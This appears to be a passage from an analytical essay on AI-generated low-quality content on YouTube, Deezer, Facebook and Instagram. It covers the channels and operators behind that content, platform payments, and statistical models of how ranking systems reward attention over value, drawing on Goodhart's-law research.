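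A few of the channels are very successful. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, many of them variations on the same set-up. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel on which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos. Its average was about 14 million views per video, compared with roughly 400 for Jo Jo Funland. Another channel, Pouty Frenchie, had 2 billion views, according to The Decoder. It shows a French bulldog driving through candy forests and eating crystal sushi, and seems to be aimed at children.

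National view totals also depend on a few hits. South Korea had 11 AI slop channels in its top 100 and Pakistan had 20, but the Korean channels had more views, with 8.45 billion compared with 5.34 billion.

Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost could earn $4.25 million a year, and The Decoder puts the ten highest earners at $33.6 million combined. Kapwing took the midpoint of the range given by Social Blade, a website that estimates income from public view counts, so these figures are not records of payments. Dividing Bandar Apna Dost's estimated income by its total views gives about $2.05 per thousand, and the same calculation for Three Minutes Wisdom gives $2.00. The estimates are little more than view counts multiplied by an assumed rate. At three cents per thousand, the lower rate in the earlier cost example, Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views would bring in about $62,000. Kapwing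 also notes that its estimates apply only if the channels earn money from their views.

A few months earlier, the Guardian had found from YouTube figures for July 2025 that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels worldwide showed only AI-generated content, as Kapwing reports. This is five times the proportion among Kapwing's top channels, but the Guardian's list ranks channels by growth, which favours new ones, and nearly all channels that publish only AI-generated video are new. Some of the growth may also be fake. Stanusch and colleagues note that several prominent AI channels showed patterns of artificially inflated growth and views in 2025. The Guardian's count is best read as a sign of how quickly AI channels were entering the competition.

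### Why most AI videos fail while feeds still fill up

Mintz and Bozzi (2025), in *Slop for Kids*, looked for AI-generated children's videos directly instead of relying on a feed, and found that few people watched most of them. They searched YouTube's database for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children, and got 9,277 results in English and 7,624 in Portuguese. Most had little to do with the study's subject, so they filtered by category and by YouTube's "made for kids" setting, and dropped videos below a minimum number of views. Both researchers reviewed the remaining 522, settled their disagreements by discussion, and identified 194 AI-generated children's videos in English and 34 in Portuguese.

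Most of the videos were nursery rhymes or lullabies with AI-generated pictures. Others retold popular stories, taught the alphabet or had Christian or Islamic themes. The median video had about 2,500 views in both languages, but one Portuguese nursery rhyme, "Boi da cara preta", had 39 million.

The study can't show what proportion of children's videos are AI-generated, because the researchers searched for videos that mentioned AI and missed those whose makers didn't disclose using it. The true median is probably lower than 2,500, since the researchers removed the least-watched videos before counting. Their sample also ends in 2024, before generators could produce convincing video with sound.

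A median of 2,500 views is compatible with a feed that is one-fifth AI-generated, as an example with invented numbers shows. In one month, producers upload a million AI-generated children's Shorts and 10,000 conventional ones. Of the AI-generated videos, 999,000 get 300 views each and the other 1,000 get a million each. The conventional videos average 300,000 views. People watch an AI-generated video for 15 seconds on average and a conventional one for 60. Because a Short starts to play as soon as it appears, the example counts every view as one recommendation.

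| | AI-generated | Conventional | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Recommendations | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 30% |
| Viewing time | 5.4 million hours | 50 million hours | 10% |

In this example, 99.9% of AI-generated videos fail, yet AI-generated videos as a whole take up nearly a third of the feed. A researcher who picked AI-generated videos at random from the uploads would almost always get a failure, but on average 77% of the AI-generated videos a child scrolled past would be hits. Mintz and Bozzi's method is similar to sampling uploads, and Kapwing's is similar to scrolling the feed.

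The ranking system can widen this difference. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) analysed 685,842 videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and general subjects, and found that YouTube disproportionately promoted videos that already had many views and likes. If children's Shorts work the same way, a clip that does well early is recommended more, while thousands of similar clips get almost no views. New accounts may be especially likely to see such hits. According to Kapwing, TikTok shows new users popular content until it learns what they like, and YouTube has just as little information about a newcomer.

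More uploads produce more hits only if the success rate doesn't fall too far. If producers in the example doubled their uploads and one in a thousand still succeeded, the AI share of recommendations would rise from 30% to 46%. The rate would probably fall, though, because the new videos would compete with the old ones for the same viewers. Some makers have also evidently found a formula that works repeatedly, since Three Minutes Wisdom could hardly have averaged 14 million views over 140 videos by luck.

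### How far uploads and listening differ on Deezer

YouTube publishes none of the three shares, but the French music service Deezer publishes two of them for AI-generated songs, which it detects and labels with its own software as they arrive. In April 2026, AI-generated tracks made up 44% of uploads to Deezer, or almost 75,000 a day, but only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Uploads of these tracks peaked in June at 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music, according to *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

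People listen to AI-generated tracks even less than the tracks' small share of streams suggests. Deezer found that 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that bots played them to collect royalties (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). If that rate still held in April 2026, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks made up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, and the tracks' share of uploads was about 100 to 300 times as large.

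This ratio is a poor guide to YouTube. Deezer has excluded AI-generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations since 2025, and it credits its own measures for their low share of streams. YouTube does recommend AI-generated videos, as every feed test has shown. Deezer's figures also compare new uploads with plays of its whole catalogue, which includes decades of older songs that people already know and choose by name, whereas the ranking system chooses nearly every video in the Shorts feed. Fraud also gives people a reason to upload music they never expect anyone to hear.

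Deezer's figures show that a platform can receive many AI-generated uploads without people listening to them much. The figures are consistent with the idea that a platform's recommendations strongly influence how much AI-generated material reaches an audience, but they don't prove it, because Deezer hasn't published what the listening share would have been without the exclusion.

### What only YouTube could measure

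Outside researchers could estimate the share of uploads that use AI by checking a random sample of YouTube videos. Researchers have already drawn such samples to measure average video length. Recognising AI would be harder. YouTube doesn't require makers to label animated AI videos for children, according to Lajka, so its labels would miss much of the relevant material. Mintz and Bozzi found that many videos fall between categories, such as conventional cartoons with AI-generated backgrounds.

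Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, told the Brookings webinar that her laboratory asks parents of toddlers to copy the links to the YouTube videos their children have watched. Her team then views the videos and rates their quality. The same method could measure what share of children's actual viewing is AI-generated, which no feed test can do. It would cover only families willing to take part, and it would not show which videos YouTube had offered but the child had skipped.

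Only YouTube has the full record of which videos it recommended, to which accounts, and how long people watched. With a reliable AI detector, it could calculate all three shares for Shorts, the main site and YouTube Kids. This would show whether Kapwing's feed contained so much AI-generated video because of the ranking system or because of the number of uploads, a question Kapwing says only Google can settle.

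Whether YouTube favors AI-generated videos depends on how their share of recommended Shorts compares with their share of uploaded Shorts. If they make up 21% of both, YouTube recommends the average AI-generated video as often as the average other video. If they make up 21% of recommendations but only 5% of uploads, it recommends them about five times as often as other videos. If they make up 21% of recommendations but 60% of uploads, it recommends them less than a fifth as often. The feed tests are compatible with all three cases.

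Until YouTube releases such data, outsiders have to rely on public view counts, which are becoming harder to compare over time. In August 2026 the company announced that it would change how it counts views (Mendez 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*). After the change, a channel's views could rise because of the new rule rather than a larger audience.

YouTube's own records also attribute some children's viewing to adults. When a two-year-old scrolls through Shorts on a parent's account, as Sims's daughter did, the videos go into the parent's history. A figure based only on YouTube Kids or supervised accounts would leave that child out.

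## Synthetic images as engagement bait on Facebook

AI-generated pictures spread on Facebook in 2023, before generators could produce convincing video. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, 2024) describes pictures of people beside their woodwork or drawings, with captions such as "Made it with my own hands". Neither the people nor the objects exist, but commenters congratulate the supposed makers. Such posts are engagement bait, meaning content made to provoke a countable reaction, such as a comment or a share, regardless of what the viewer gets from it.

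### From a comment to a payment

The operator of a Facebook page generates a picture and adds a caption that invites a response. Some followers react, comment or share. Facebook's ranking system favours posts that seem likely to get such responses, so it also shows the picture to people who don't follow the page. If they respond too, the picture spreads further. The operator can then collect payments from Facebook, send people to a website full of advertisements, sell or rent out the page, or try to defraud the commenters.

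Synthetic engagement bait depends on Facebook recommending posts from accounts that users don't follow. According to DiResta and Goldstein, these "unconnected posts" accounted for 8% of views in the main feed in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which covers the United States, puts the share at 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second. These figures show that a page can reach far more people than before without first gaining them as followers, but they include human-made posts, so they don't measure how much AI-generated material people see.

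Outsiders can't see how much a comment adds to a post's score, and DiResta and Goldstein only suspect that engagement explains the recommendations. Jason Koebler of 404 Media tested the idea in 2024 with new accounts. On one, he liked and commented on AI-generated images, and a few likes were enough to produce a feed that was at least 80% AI-generated, which shows how strongly the ranking system responds to engagement. On another, before he had interacted with anything, six of the first ten posts were AI spam, though ten posts are too few to estimate what new users typically see.

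### The 125 pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study

DiResta, then at Stanford, and Goldstein, at Georgetown, published their study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2024. They examined 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images.

The researchers first searched for captions that many pages had copied from one another, using CrowdTangle, a tool Meta then provided for tracking public posts. They then checked other pages with the same posts or owners. They found more leads in Facebook groups devoted to spotting AI images, and after several days of this work Facebook began to recommend further examples in their own feeds. They identified the images by errors, such as a sculptor with three hands, and by long runs of pictures in the same style.

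In April 2024 the pages had a median of 81,000 followers, and a few very large pages raised the mean to 146,681. Houses and cabins were a common theme on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. One picture, also captioned "Made it with my own hands!", showed Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs. It received 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

The most-viewed image, a picture of a kitchen posted by a former cooking page, was among Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and more than 1.9 million interactions. At most about one view in 20 led to a reaction, comment or share, so the interaction count doesn't show whether people enjoyed or ignored the picture the rest of the time.

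DiResta and Goldstein sorted the operators into three types.

- **Spam pages** posted low-effort material at high frequency, and either used clickbait to send people to outside websites or had suspicious follower growth.
- **Scam pages** deceived followers by taking over other people's pages, giving false identities or selling products that didn't exist.
- **Other creators** posted many AI images without disclosing it, but the researchers found no clear evidence of manipulation.

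Spam pages often put the website's address in the first comment rather than in the post, possibly because posts with outside links rarely reach strangers. Meta's later figures are consistent with this explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, posts with outside links made up only about 0.5% of views of posts from sources the viewer wasn't connected to.

Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, and the old names often referred to unrelated subjects. The page "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring rock business and had about 9,400 followers. After someone took it over and renamed it in December 2023, it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. DiResta told 404 Media that such jumps could only come from a click farm, an operation that sells fake engagement.

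The researchers report that many commenters seemed unaware that the images were AI-generated, but they did not count how many. A minority recognised that the images were AI-generated and posted warnings. The sample does not fully represent Facebook in 2024, because it consists mostly of English-language pages and favours careless operators, whose mistakes gave them away. The researchers interviewed no operators, so they inferred motives from what the pages did.

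### Real commenters and fake ones

Koebler's reporting suggests that different images attract different commenters. He traced one AI-generated image of an unfinished deck to a real photograph that a home-improvement website had published in 2013. Hundreds of users commented, many with detailed advice about joists and waterproofing. They appeared to be real people, with family photographs and birthday messages on their profiles, and several claimed to be carpenters or contractors.

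Bizarre images, such as an amputee Jesus in an Uncle Sam hat, drew strings of comments like "Amen" and "Happy birthday". Koebler messaged about 300 people who had commented on such images and got four replies, none of them informative. Many of the commenters' profiles showed no recent activity except shared memes and AI images. One woman wrote about her family only in Greenlandic but commented on AI spam only in English, which led Koebler to think that someone else was also using her account.

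An account that doesn't reply isn't necessarily fake, since people often ignore messages from strangers. But if Koebler is right, the crab's 209,000 reactions may be a poor measure of what people like. Fake engagement would make the proxy fail differently from a toddler's watch time, because the toddler is at least watching, while a hijacked account's reaction doesn't reflect anyone's interest in the picture. Facebook may still recommend the post to real people because of fake reactions.

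### The people who make the images

404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* opens with Gyan Abhishek, who teaches viewers in Hindi on YouTube how to make money from AI images on Facebook. In one video he points to an AI-generated picture of a starving old man covered in insects and says that emotional viewers will like, comment on and share it. He says another picture, of a man being eaten by insects, must have earned $100 from its 700 likes, and that Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes. He also recommends targeting American viewers, because advertisers pay more to reach them.

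Abhishek's figures don't quite match, since 700 likes at that rate would earn $70. The rate is also hard to believe. If Facebook had paid it for the kitchen picture's 1.9 million interactions, that one post would have earned about $190,000. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarises the same investigation, gives a more plausible example. On a podcast, a spammer showed an earnings page that listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves.

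People in India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia were posting dozens of images a day, and some used automated tools to post hundreds. They bought guides on the online marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad and got ready-made prompts from channels on the messaging app Telegram. Those who posted steadily could be invited to join Facebook's bonus programme. After that, most posts might earn a few cents, while an occasional post could earn hundreds of dollars.

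Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani man who lives entirely on such payments, told the BBC in 2025 that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it attracted Western viewers. He estimated that their views were worth eight times as much as views from Asia. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), another man in Pakistan said he earned about $1,500 a month from one page, Britain Today. It had 192,000 followers and published anti-Muslim posts for a British audience, including a fake speech by the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The man had paid other creators to teach him and now has students of his own.

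He told the reporters, in Urdu, that his English was too poor for him to understand the posts. They doubted he could have missed all the visual clues. Even so, he did not need to write English himself, because AI tools now let an operator publish speeches and captions in a language he can hardly read, whereas the live-action Elsagate skits had avoided the need for translation by leaving out dialogue.

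Operators also change subjects when returns fall. Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop* quotes 404 Media on a move from posts about Jesus, dream homes and birthdays to inspirational stories about Elon Musk aimed at Americans. In 2025 many pages turned to invented Holocaust victims. Martin Degeling, one of Stanusch's co-authors, told the news agency AFP that provoking emotional responses requires constantly switching topics (Malay Mail, 2025).

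The process is easiest to follow on Instagram, which Meta also owns. Thomas's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich By Exploiting Disasters* tracked an account called FutureRiderUS during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Its videos of futuristic motorcycles had been getting 20,000 to 30,000 views. A fake video of the Hollywood sign on fire got a million, and one of firefighters rescuing baby animals got 23 million. When interest in the firefighters faded, the account dropped them and kept the animals. It later posted about Gaza, got fewer than 10,000 views in nearly a day, and next posted a video of a bear eating honey.

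Seven of the videos the account posted over about 24 hours drew about 94 million views in total. Influencers told Thomas that Instagram was paying roughly $100 to $120 per million views, so the seven videos would have earned about $9,400 to $11,300. The operator also sold a $19.99 course that included a recording of someone going from prompt to upload in seven minutes.

### What Facebook pays for

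The "performance bonus" in Abhishek's video was one of several schemes. Fortune (2025) reported that a single programme, Content Monetization, would replace it and two other Facebook programmes for sharing advertising revenue from videos. People can join the new programme only by invitation.

According to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Reels, which include both short and long videos, accounted for 60%. The rest, almost $1.2 billion, went to photos, text posts and Stories. Meta doesn't say how much of the money went to AI-generated posts.

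Dividing the total by the number of recipients gives a modest average of about $185 to $250 a year, depending on which count is used. Rest of World's *Creators are Cashing in on a "Facebook Renaissance"* (2026) reports that participation grew from under 3 million to 12 million in just over a year. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation count of around 16.2 million paid accounts in 2025. The operator of Britain Today said he earned six to eight times the average annual amount every month. People who are interviewed by journalists or who sell courses are probably among the most successful.

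Meta announced in the same document that it would put more emphasis on rewarding original content, deeper engagement, longer watch time and "qualified views" (views that may be eligible for payment). The previous July it had removed more than 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement, including some that recycled other people's posts, according to AdExchanger's *Platforms Dial Back The Slop; Bullying The Media* (2025). A rule against copying is poorly suited to generated images, because a new picture of an imaginary child and sculpture isn't a copy of anyone's post, even if thousands of others look much like it.

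The loss of payments may not be permanent either. The campaign group What To Fix studied how Facebook pays accounts that repeatedly spread false claims. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the findings, 84% of the accounts that lost their payments got them back, more than half of them in under a month. The study concerned misinformation, so the rate for engagement bait could be different.

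### Meta's labels and its plans for AI content

Meta does not object to AI-generated posts as such. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages creators to use AI tools for high-quality content and acts against inauthentic engagement, whether or not AI is involved. Meta told the BBC that the fake Holocaust photographs broke no content rule, but it removed the pages and groups involved for impersonating others or trading in pages.

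In late 2024, a Meta vice president predicted that AI-run accounts with their own profiles would post alongside human users, according to Tubefilter's *In the midst of Slopageddon* (2026). Li and Banks cite a more recent interview in which Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, said that Facebook treats AI-generated posts the same as human-made ones. Meta has also opened Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, which critics blame for lowering the quality of what people see.

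Meta's main concession to viewers is an "AI info" label, which users must add to photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. The rule, as quoted by Stanusch and colleagues, does not mention still images, the usual form of engagement bait on Facebook. For still images, Meta relies on uploaders to disclose AI use voluntarily and on hidden markers that some image generators add to their files.

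Many AI-generated images carry no label saying so. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found labels on some of the fake photographs on Facebook but not on many others. On Instagram, Stanusch and colleagues found 13 AI-generated posts, of which only three were labelled. FutureRiderUS did label its fire videos, but Thomas found that the label took 5.5 seconds to appear, after the location and the song title. Most commenters still seemed to think the scenes were real.

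### A larger network that earns its money elsewhere

No one has repeated DiResta and Goldstein's study with the same method. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest later count, covers fabricated news. It traced 340 coordinated pages, most of them run from Vietnam, that published AI-written stories about politicians, celebrities and sport. These pages had posted 355,296 times since the start of 2025, including 3,919 times on one day in May 2026. The researchers checked 5,894 posts aimed at Canadians and found that 54% were false or unsupported.

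The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 267 each. The median page had 11,000 followers, compared with 81,000 in the 2024 study, but the two samples are too different to infer a trend. The network reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties, which suggests it was seeking clicks rather than votes. The clicks led to websites that ran ads placed through Google and other automated exchanges.

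Neither such counts nor lists of the most popular posts can show what share of the Facebook feed is AI-generated. The 20 most-viewed posts of the second quarter of 2026 together accounted for about 0.03% of views in the American feed, so knowing whether they were AI-generated would leave the other 99.97% of views unexplained.

### How the images differ from children's video

A YouTube channel for toddlers gains from every minute a child keeps watching, but a Facebook page needs people to act, because they can take in a picture at a glance. A comment isn't necessarily a better sign of value than watch time, even though it takes more effort, because the captions ask for comments and people may answer out of kindness or piety. The carpenters who found fault with the imaginary deck added to its comment count just as its admirers did. Unless the ranking system discounts hostile comments, a warning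 that a picture is fake helps it spread.

Adults can judge better than toddlers whether they like what they see, but they have difficulty knowing whether it is real. How much that matters depends on the picture. It matters little to someone looking for cabin ideas if the cabin is AI-generated. A fake photograph of an Auschwitz prisoner is worthless as a record and can damage trust in real photographs. Pawel Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial told the BBC that people had begun to dismiss the memorial's own photographs as AI-generated. But Thomas found that some viewers of the fire videos were annoyed to be told the scenes weren't real, because they valued seeing brave firefighters whether or not the events had happened.

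The children's channels discussed earlier get most of their income from YouTube. Facebook also pays some operators, but others use it only to reach an audience. If Meta stopped paying for AI-generated posts, someone like the operator of Britain Today would lose his income from the page, while the Vietnamese network would still earn money from its websites.

### What became cheaper

Filling a Facebook page cost almost nothing even before image generators, because an operator could copy other people's photographs. AI mainly reduced the cost of making new pictures. Early operators took real photographs that had gone viral and used AI to make many slightly different versions. DiResta and Goldstein saw pages post dozens of pictures of snow carvings, then of watermelon carvings, then of plates of sushi. On Facebook, AI mainly made such variants cheaper, whereas on YouTube it also made it cheaper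 to publish more videos, so the two effects are hard to separate there.

Some of the Holocaust pages published more than 50 posts a day, and Britain Today earned $1,500 a month. A page that posted 50 times a day and earned that much would make about $1 a post. If an hour of work is worth $5, as in the earlier example of a short video, each post would have to take less than 12 minutes to be profitable. That is enough time to copy or generate a picture, but not to carve a sculpture and photograph it.

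Some pages in the 2024 study were older than the image generators, so the researchers could compare what those pages posted before and after the generators appeared. They found that several had posted mostly clickbait links, then switched to AI images and posted more often. Jo Jo Funland can't be compared this way because it opened when AI video was already cheap.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of cost. DiResta and Goldstein suggest that operators may have switched because they thought the ranking system favoured pictures over links. Unconnected posts' share of views also tripled between 2021 and 2023, so an eye-catching picture could reach more strangers just as it became cheaper to make. Pages that kept copying real photographs faced the same ranking system without relying on cheaper images, so if their audiences grew as fast over those years, the fall in cost would explain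 little of the growth.

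## How a larger pool of videos can widen the gap

As videos become cheaper to generate, ranking systems have more of them to choose from. A larger pool can widen the gap between proxy and goal even if no producer tries to trick anyone, because the top-scoring video usually gets part of its score from something other than its value.

Suppose each video has a value to the viewer, V, and a component, X, that captures attention without adding value. Cartoon heads floating onto the wrong bodies, for example, would add to X. The ranking system can measure only the score, M = V + X, and shows the highest-scoring of n videos. The gap for that video is M − V, which equals X. The numbers in this model are illustrative and don't come from a real feed.

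### The best of 100 and the best of 10,000

Suppose V and X each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are also independent, so a video's value doesn't help predict its X. The scores then follow a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. Multiplying by 1.41 gives expected winning scores of 3.55 and 5.45. Because V and X vary equally, each makes up half of any score on average. The winner's expected V is therefore 1.77 in the small pool and 2.72 in the large one.

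The gap also grows from 1.77 to 2.72, but viewers gain almost a full point of value, so a wider gap doesn't by itself mean that people are getting worse videos.

Economists have used similar reasoning to defend an increase in supply. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2016), Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that if nobody can predict which songs listeners will like, releasing more of them produces some unexpected successes. In their model, tripling the number of songs when success is unpredictable benefits consumers far more, perhaps over ten times more, than it would if the extra songs were the least appealing ones.

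### Adding worse videos to the pool

The result changes if the additional videos are worse on average. Suppose the original 100 videos are human-made, and producers add 10,000 AI videos whose value averages 2 points lower but whose X has the same distribution as that of the human-made videos.

The best AI video now scores 3.45 on average, almost as much as the best human video's 3.55, and an AI video ranks first about 46% of the time. But an AI video is worth one point less, on average, than a human video with the same score. A human video that scores 4 has, on average, a V of 2 and an X of 2. AI videos score −2 on average, so one that scores 4 is 6 points above that average. On average, half of those 6 points come from V, giving the video a V of 1 and an X of 3.

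| AI videos added to 100 human ones | Chance that an AI video wins | Top score | Value of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.59 | 1.69 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 46% | 3.79 | 1.44 | 2.35 |
| 100,000 | 83% | 4.28 | 1.31 | 2.97 |
| 1 million | 96% | 4.89 | 1.48 | 3.41 |
| 10 million | 99% | 5.50 | 1.76 | 3.74 |

With 10,000 AI videos, the top score rises while the winner's value falls from 1.77 to 1.44. A platform that measured only engagement would see an improvement. Value starts to recover somewhere beyond 100,000 AI videos, because a big enough pool contains a few very good ones, but it takes about ten million to return to 1.77. The gap between the winner's score and its value widens throughout, even while value is recovering.

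The result depends on how much worse the AI videos are. If they averaged one point lower instead of two, adding 10,000 of them would raise the winner's value slightly, to 1.80.

### What happened to e-books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel measured a similar change in the market for e-books. They point out that when the number of books rises and their average quality falls, the hundredth-best book could be better or worse than before. They tested which had happened on Amazon, using a sample of more than 333,000 e-books released between 2020 and 2025.

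Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, and average quality fell, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The 100 best books in each category and month were about as good as before, while those ranked below them had improved. Reimers and Waldfogel, who conducted the study, also ran AI-detection software on over 50,000 randomly chosen titles. The share in which it detected AI rose from roughly zero in 2022 to over 60% during 2025, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). Those books had fewer readers and lower star ratings, but the number and quality of human-written books held steady.

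The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk as the study has been revised. The January 2026 version suggested that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. NBER's summary in May put the gain from the actual increase in releases at about 5%, and the loss at 13% if average quality had fallen as much without any extra books. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), concludes that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

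So a larger and worse pool can still leave people slightly better off. However, the study's main measure of quality is the number of ratings a book has received, which records behaviour and so is closer to M than to V. Book buyers can also read reviews and a sample before they choose, while a toddler watching Shorts sees whatever plays next.

### When the ranking system has to guess the score

In the model so far, the ranking system has every video's score from the start. In practice, it has to show a new video to some people to measure their reactions, and a larger pool leaves fewer of these trial viewers for each video.

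*After One-Click Video* simulates this problem. Each new video goes to 100 people, and the successful ones advance to 500 and then to 2,500. Total trial views at each stage are fixed, so when uploads rise tenfold, each video gets a tenth of the viewers and luck matters more. At the start, 5% of uploads are good. Almost all videos in the final stage are good until uploads triple, but the share of good videos drops to about 12% when uploads rise tenfold and to 0.1% when they rise a hundredfold.

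The simulation assumes that all the additional videos are mediocre. Even if good videos multiplied as fast as the rest, they would make up only about 10% of the final stage after a hundredfold increase in uploads, so noisier testing alone causes much of the decline. If producers instead build every additional video to barely pass the test, tripling the uploads is enough to cut the share of good videos to about 7%.

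The exact thresholds mean little. When the authors halved or doubled one assumption at a time, the point at which good videos became a minority ranged from about three to 40 times the original number of uploads. They based the trial stages on their own experience as video makers, because platforms don't publish how they test new videos.

The simulation also lets the platform judge a video only by its trial views, whereas YouTube can use the channel's record. After Jo Jo Funland had published thousands of videos that averaged 400 views, YouTube had little reason to give the next one many trial views. A record is less useful against operators who keep opening new accounts.

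### Heavy tails and the forms of Goodhart's law

Extreme values of X are much more common if X has a heavy tail than if it follows a bell curve, where they are very rare. With a heavy tail, a larger pool can make the winner worse even if the added videos are no worse on average.

Suppose that one video in 1,000 gets 10 extra points of X, regardless of its value. A pool of 100 seldom contains such a video, so the winner's expected value is about 1.6, slightly below the original 1.77. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten such videos, and one of them almost certainly wins. The ranking system is then in effect choosing the best of ten videos instead of the best of 10,000, so the winner's expected value drops to about 1.1.

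*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three ways a measure can fail as selection becomes stricter.

- **Benign.** Among the top-scoring videos, the score tells us less and less about value, but value keeps rising towards its maximum.
- **Weak.** Value stays below some level short of its maximum, however strict the selection.
- **Strong.** Value falls towards its minimum.

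They reserve "no Goodhart" for cases where the score remains informative and value reaches its maximum.

Their work builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which proved that if X and V are independent, the outcome depends on how their tails compare. If both follow bell curves, the failure is benign. If V has an upper limit and X follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker than a bell curve's, value rises for a while and then levels off.

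A still thicker tail can make further selection harmful. When V has an upper limit and X follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the average value of the selected videos first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to the average of the whole pool, the same as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this effect strong because higher scores go with lower value among the top videos. Under the later definitions it is only weak, because value returns to its average rather than its minimum.

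If both V and X follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. When V does, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to value at the top, because only a superb video can score that high. When X does, higher scores eventually go with lower value, though this may happen only under very strict selection. In one of the paper's examples, the harm appears only when the system picks about one candidate in four million.

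In other cases it appears much sooner. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for when X follows a power law, choosing less than the top 14% can already be counterproductive if score and value have a correlation of 0.99 across the whole pool. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed shows each person far less than 1% of what is available, so a high overall correlation between watch time and value would not prove that the videos at the top of the feed are valuable.

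The pool of human and AI videos in the earlier table has no heavy tail, and its failure is benign in the long run. Value recovers at ten million AI videos and would keep rising with more. But the theorems describe what happens as selection gets ever stricter, so they don't rule out a long period when viewers are worse off.

Nobody has shown whether the tails are heavy or light for video. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that errors with heavy tails can allow very high scores without any real improvement. The reward models they tested, which score a language model's answers during training, appeared to have light tails.

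### What the independence assumption leaves out

In children's videos, quality and the ability to hold attention are probably not independent. A producer willing to show a crying girl and floating heads can hold attention in ways that the maker of a careful counting song would reject. But a child may also keep watching the song because it is good.

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out what happens to bell curves without the assumption. At high scores, each extra point of score brings, on average, this much value:

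(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X, and c is their covariance, which is negative if videos that capture attention tend to have low value. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the result is one half, as in the first example. Their proof that value keeps rising covers cases where V varies more than X.

Outside those cases, the formula can turn negative. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with V, so that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Each extra point of score then lowers expected value by a quarter of a point. The ranking system would favor worse videos on average, even without heavy tails, because tricks vary more than quality and tend to come with bad videos.

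Dependence between X and a video's value is more dangerous when X has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where X averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, so the score looks equally reliable for good and bad videos, but X has the thickest tail for the worst videos. As selection becomes stricter in this case, the winner's expected value falls without limit.

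X may also depend on what the ranking system has already shown. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends. They drew 100,000 candidate recommendation algorithms and scored each with a test that underestimated this drift. Across all the candidates, the test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the algorithm with the best test score produced a satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows how using a reasonable test to choose a system can lead to a very bad choice.

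### Testing variants and copying the winners

Producers can also raise X directly by testing many versions of the same idea. Suppose the idea's value is fixed and its versions differ only in X. The best of ten versions then gains 1.54 points of score on average, and the best of 100 gains 2.51. All of this gain comes from X, whereas half of the winner's score is value when the ranking system chooses among unrelated videos.

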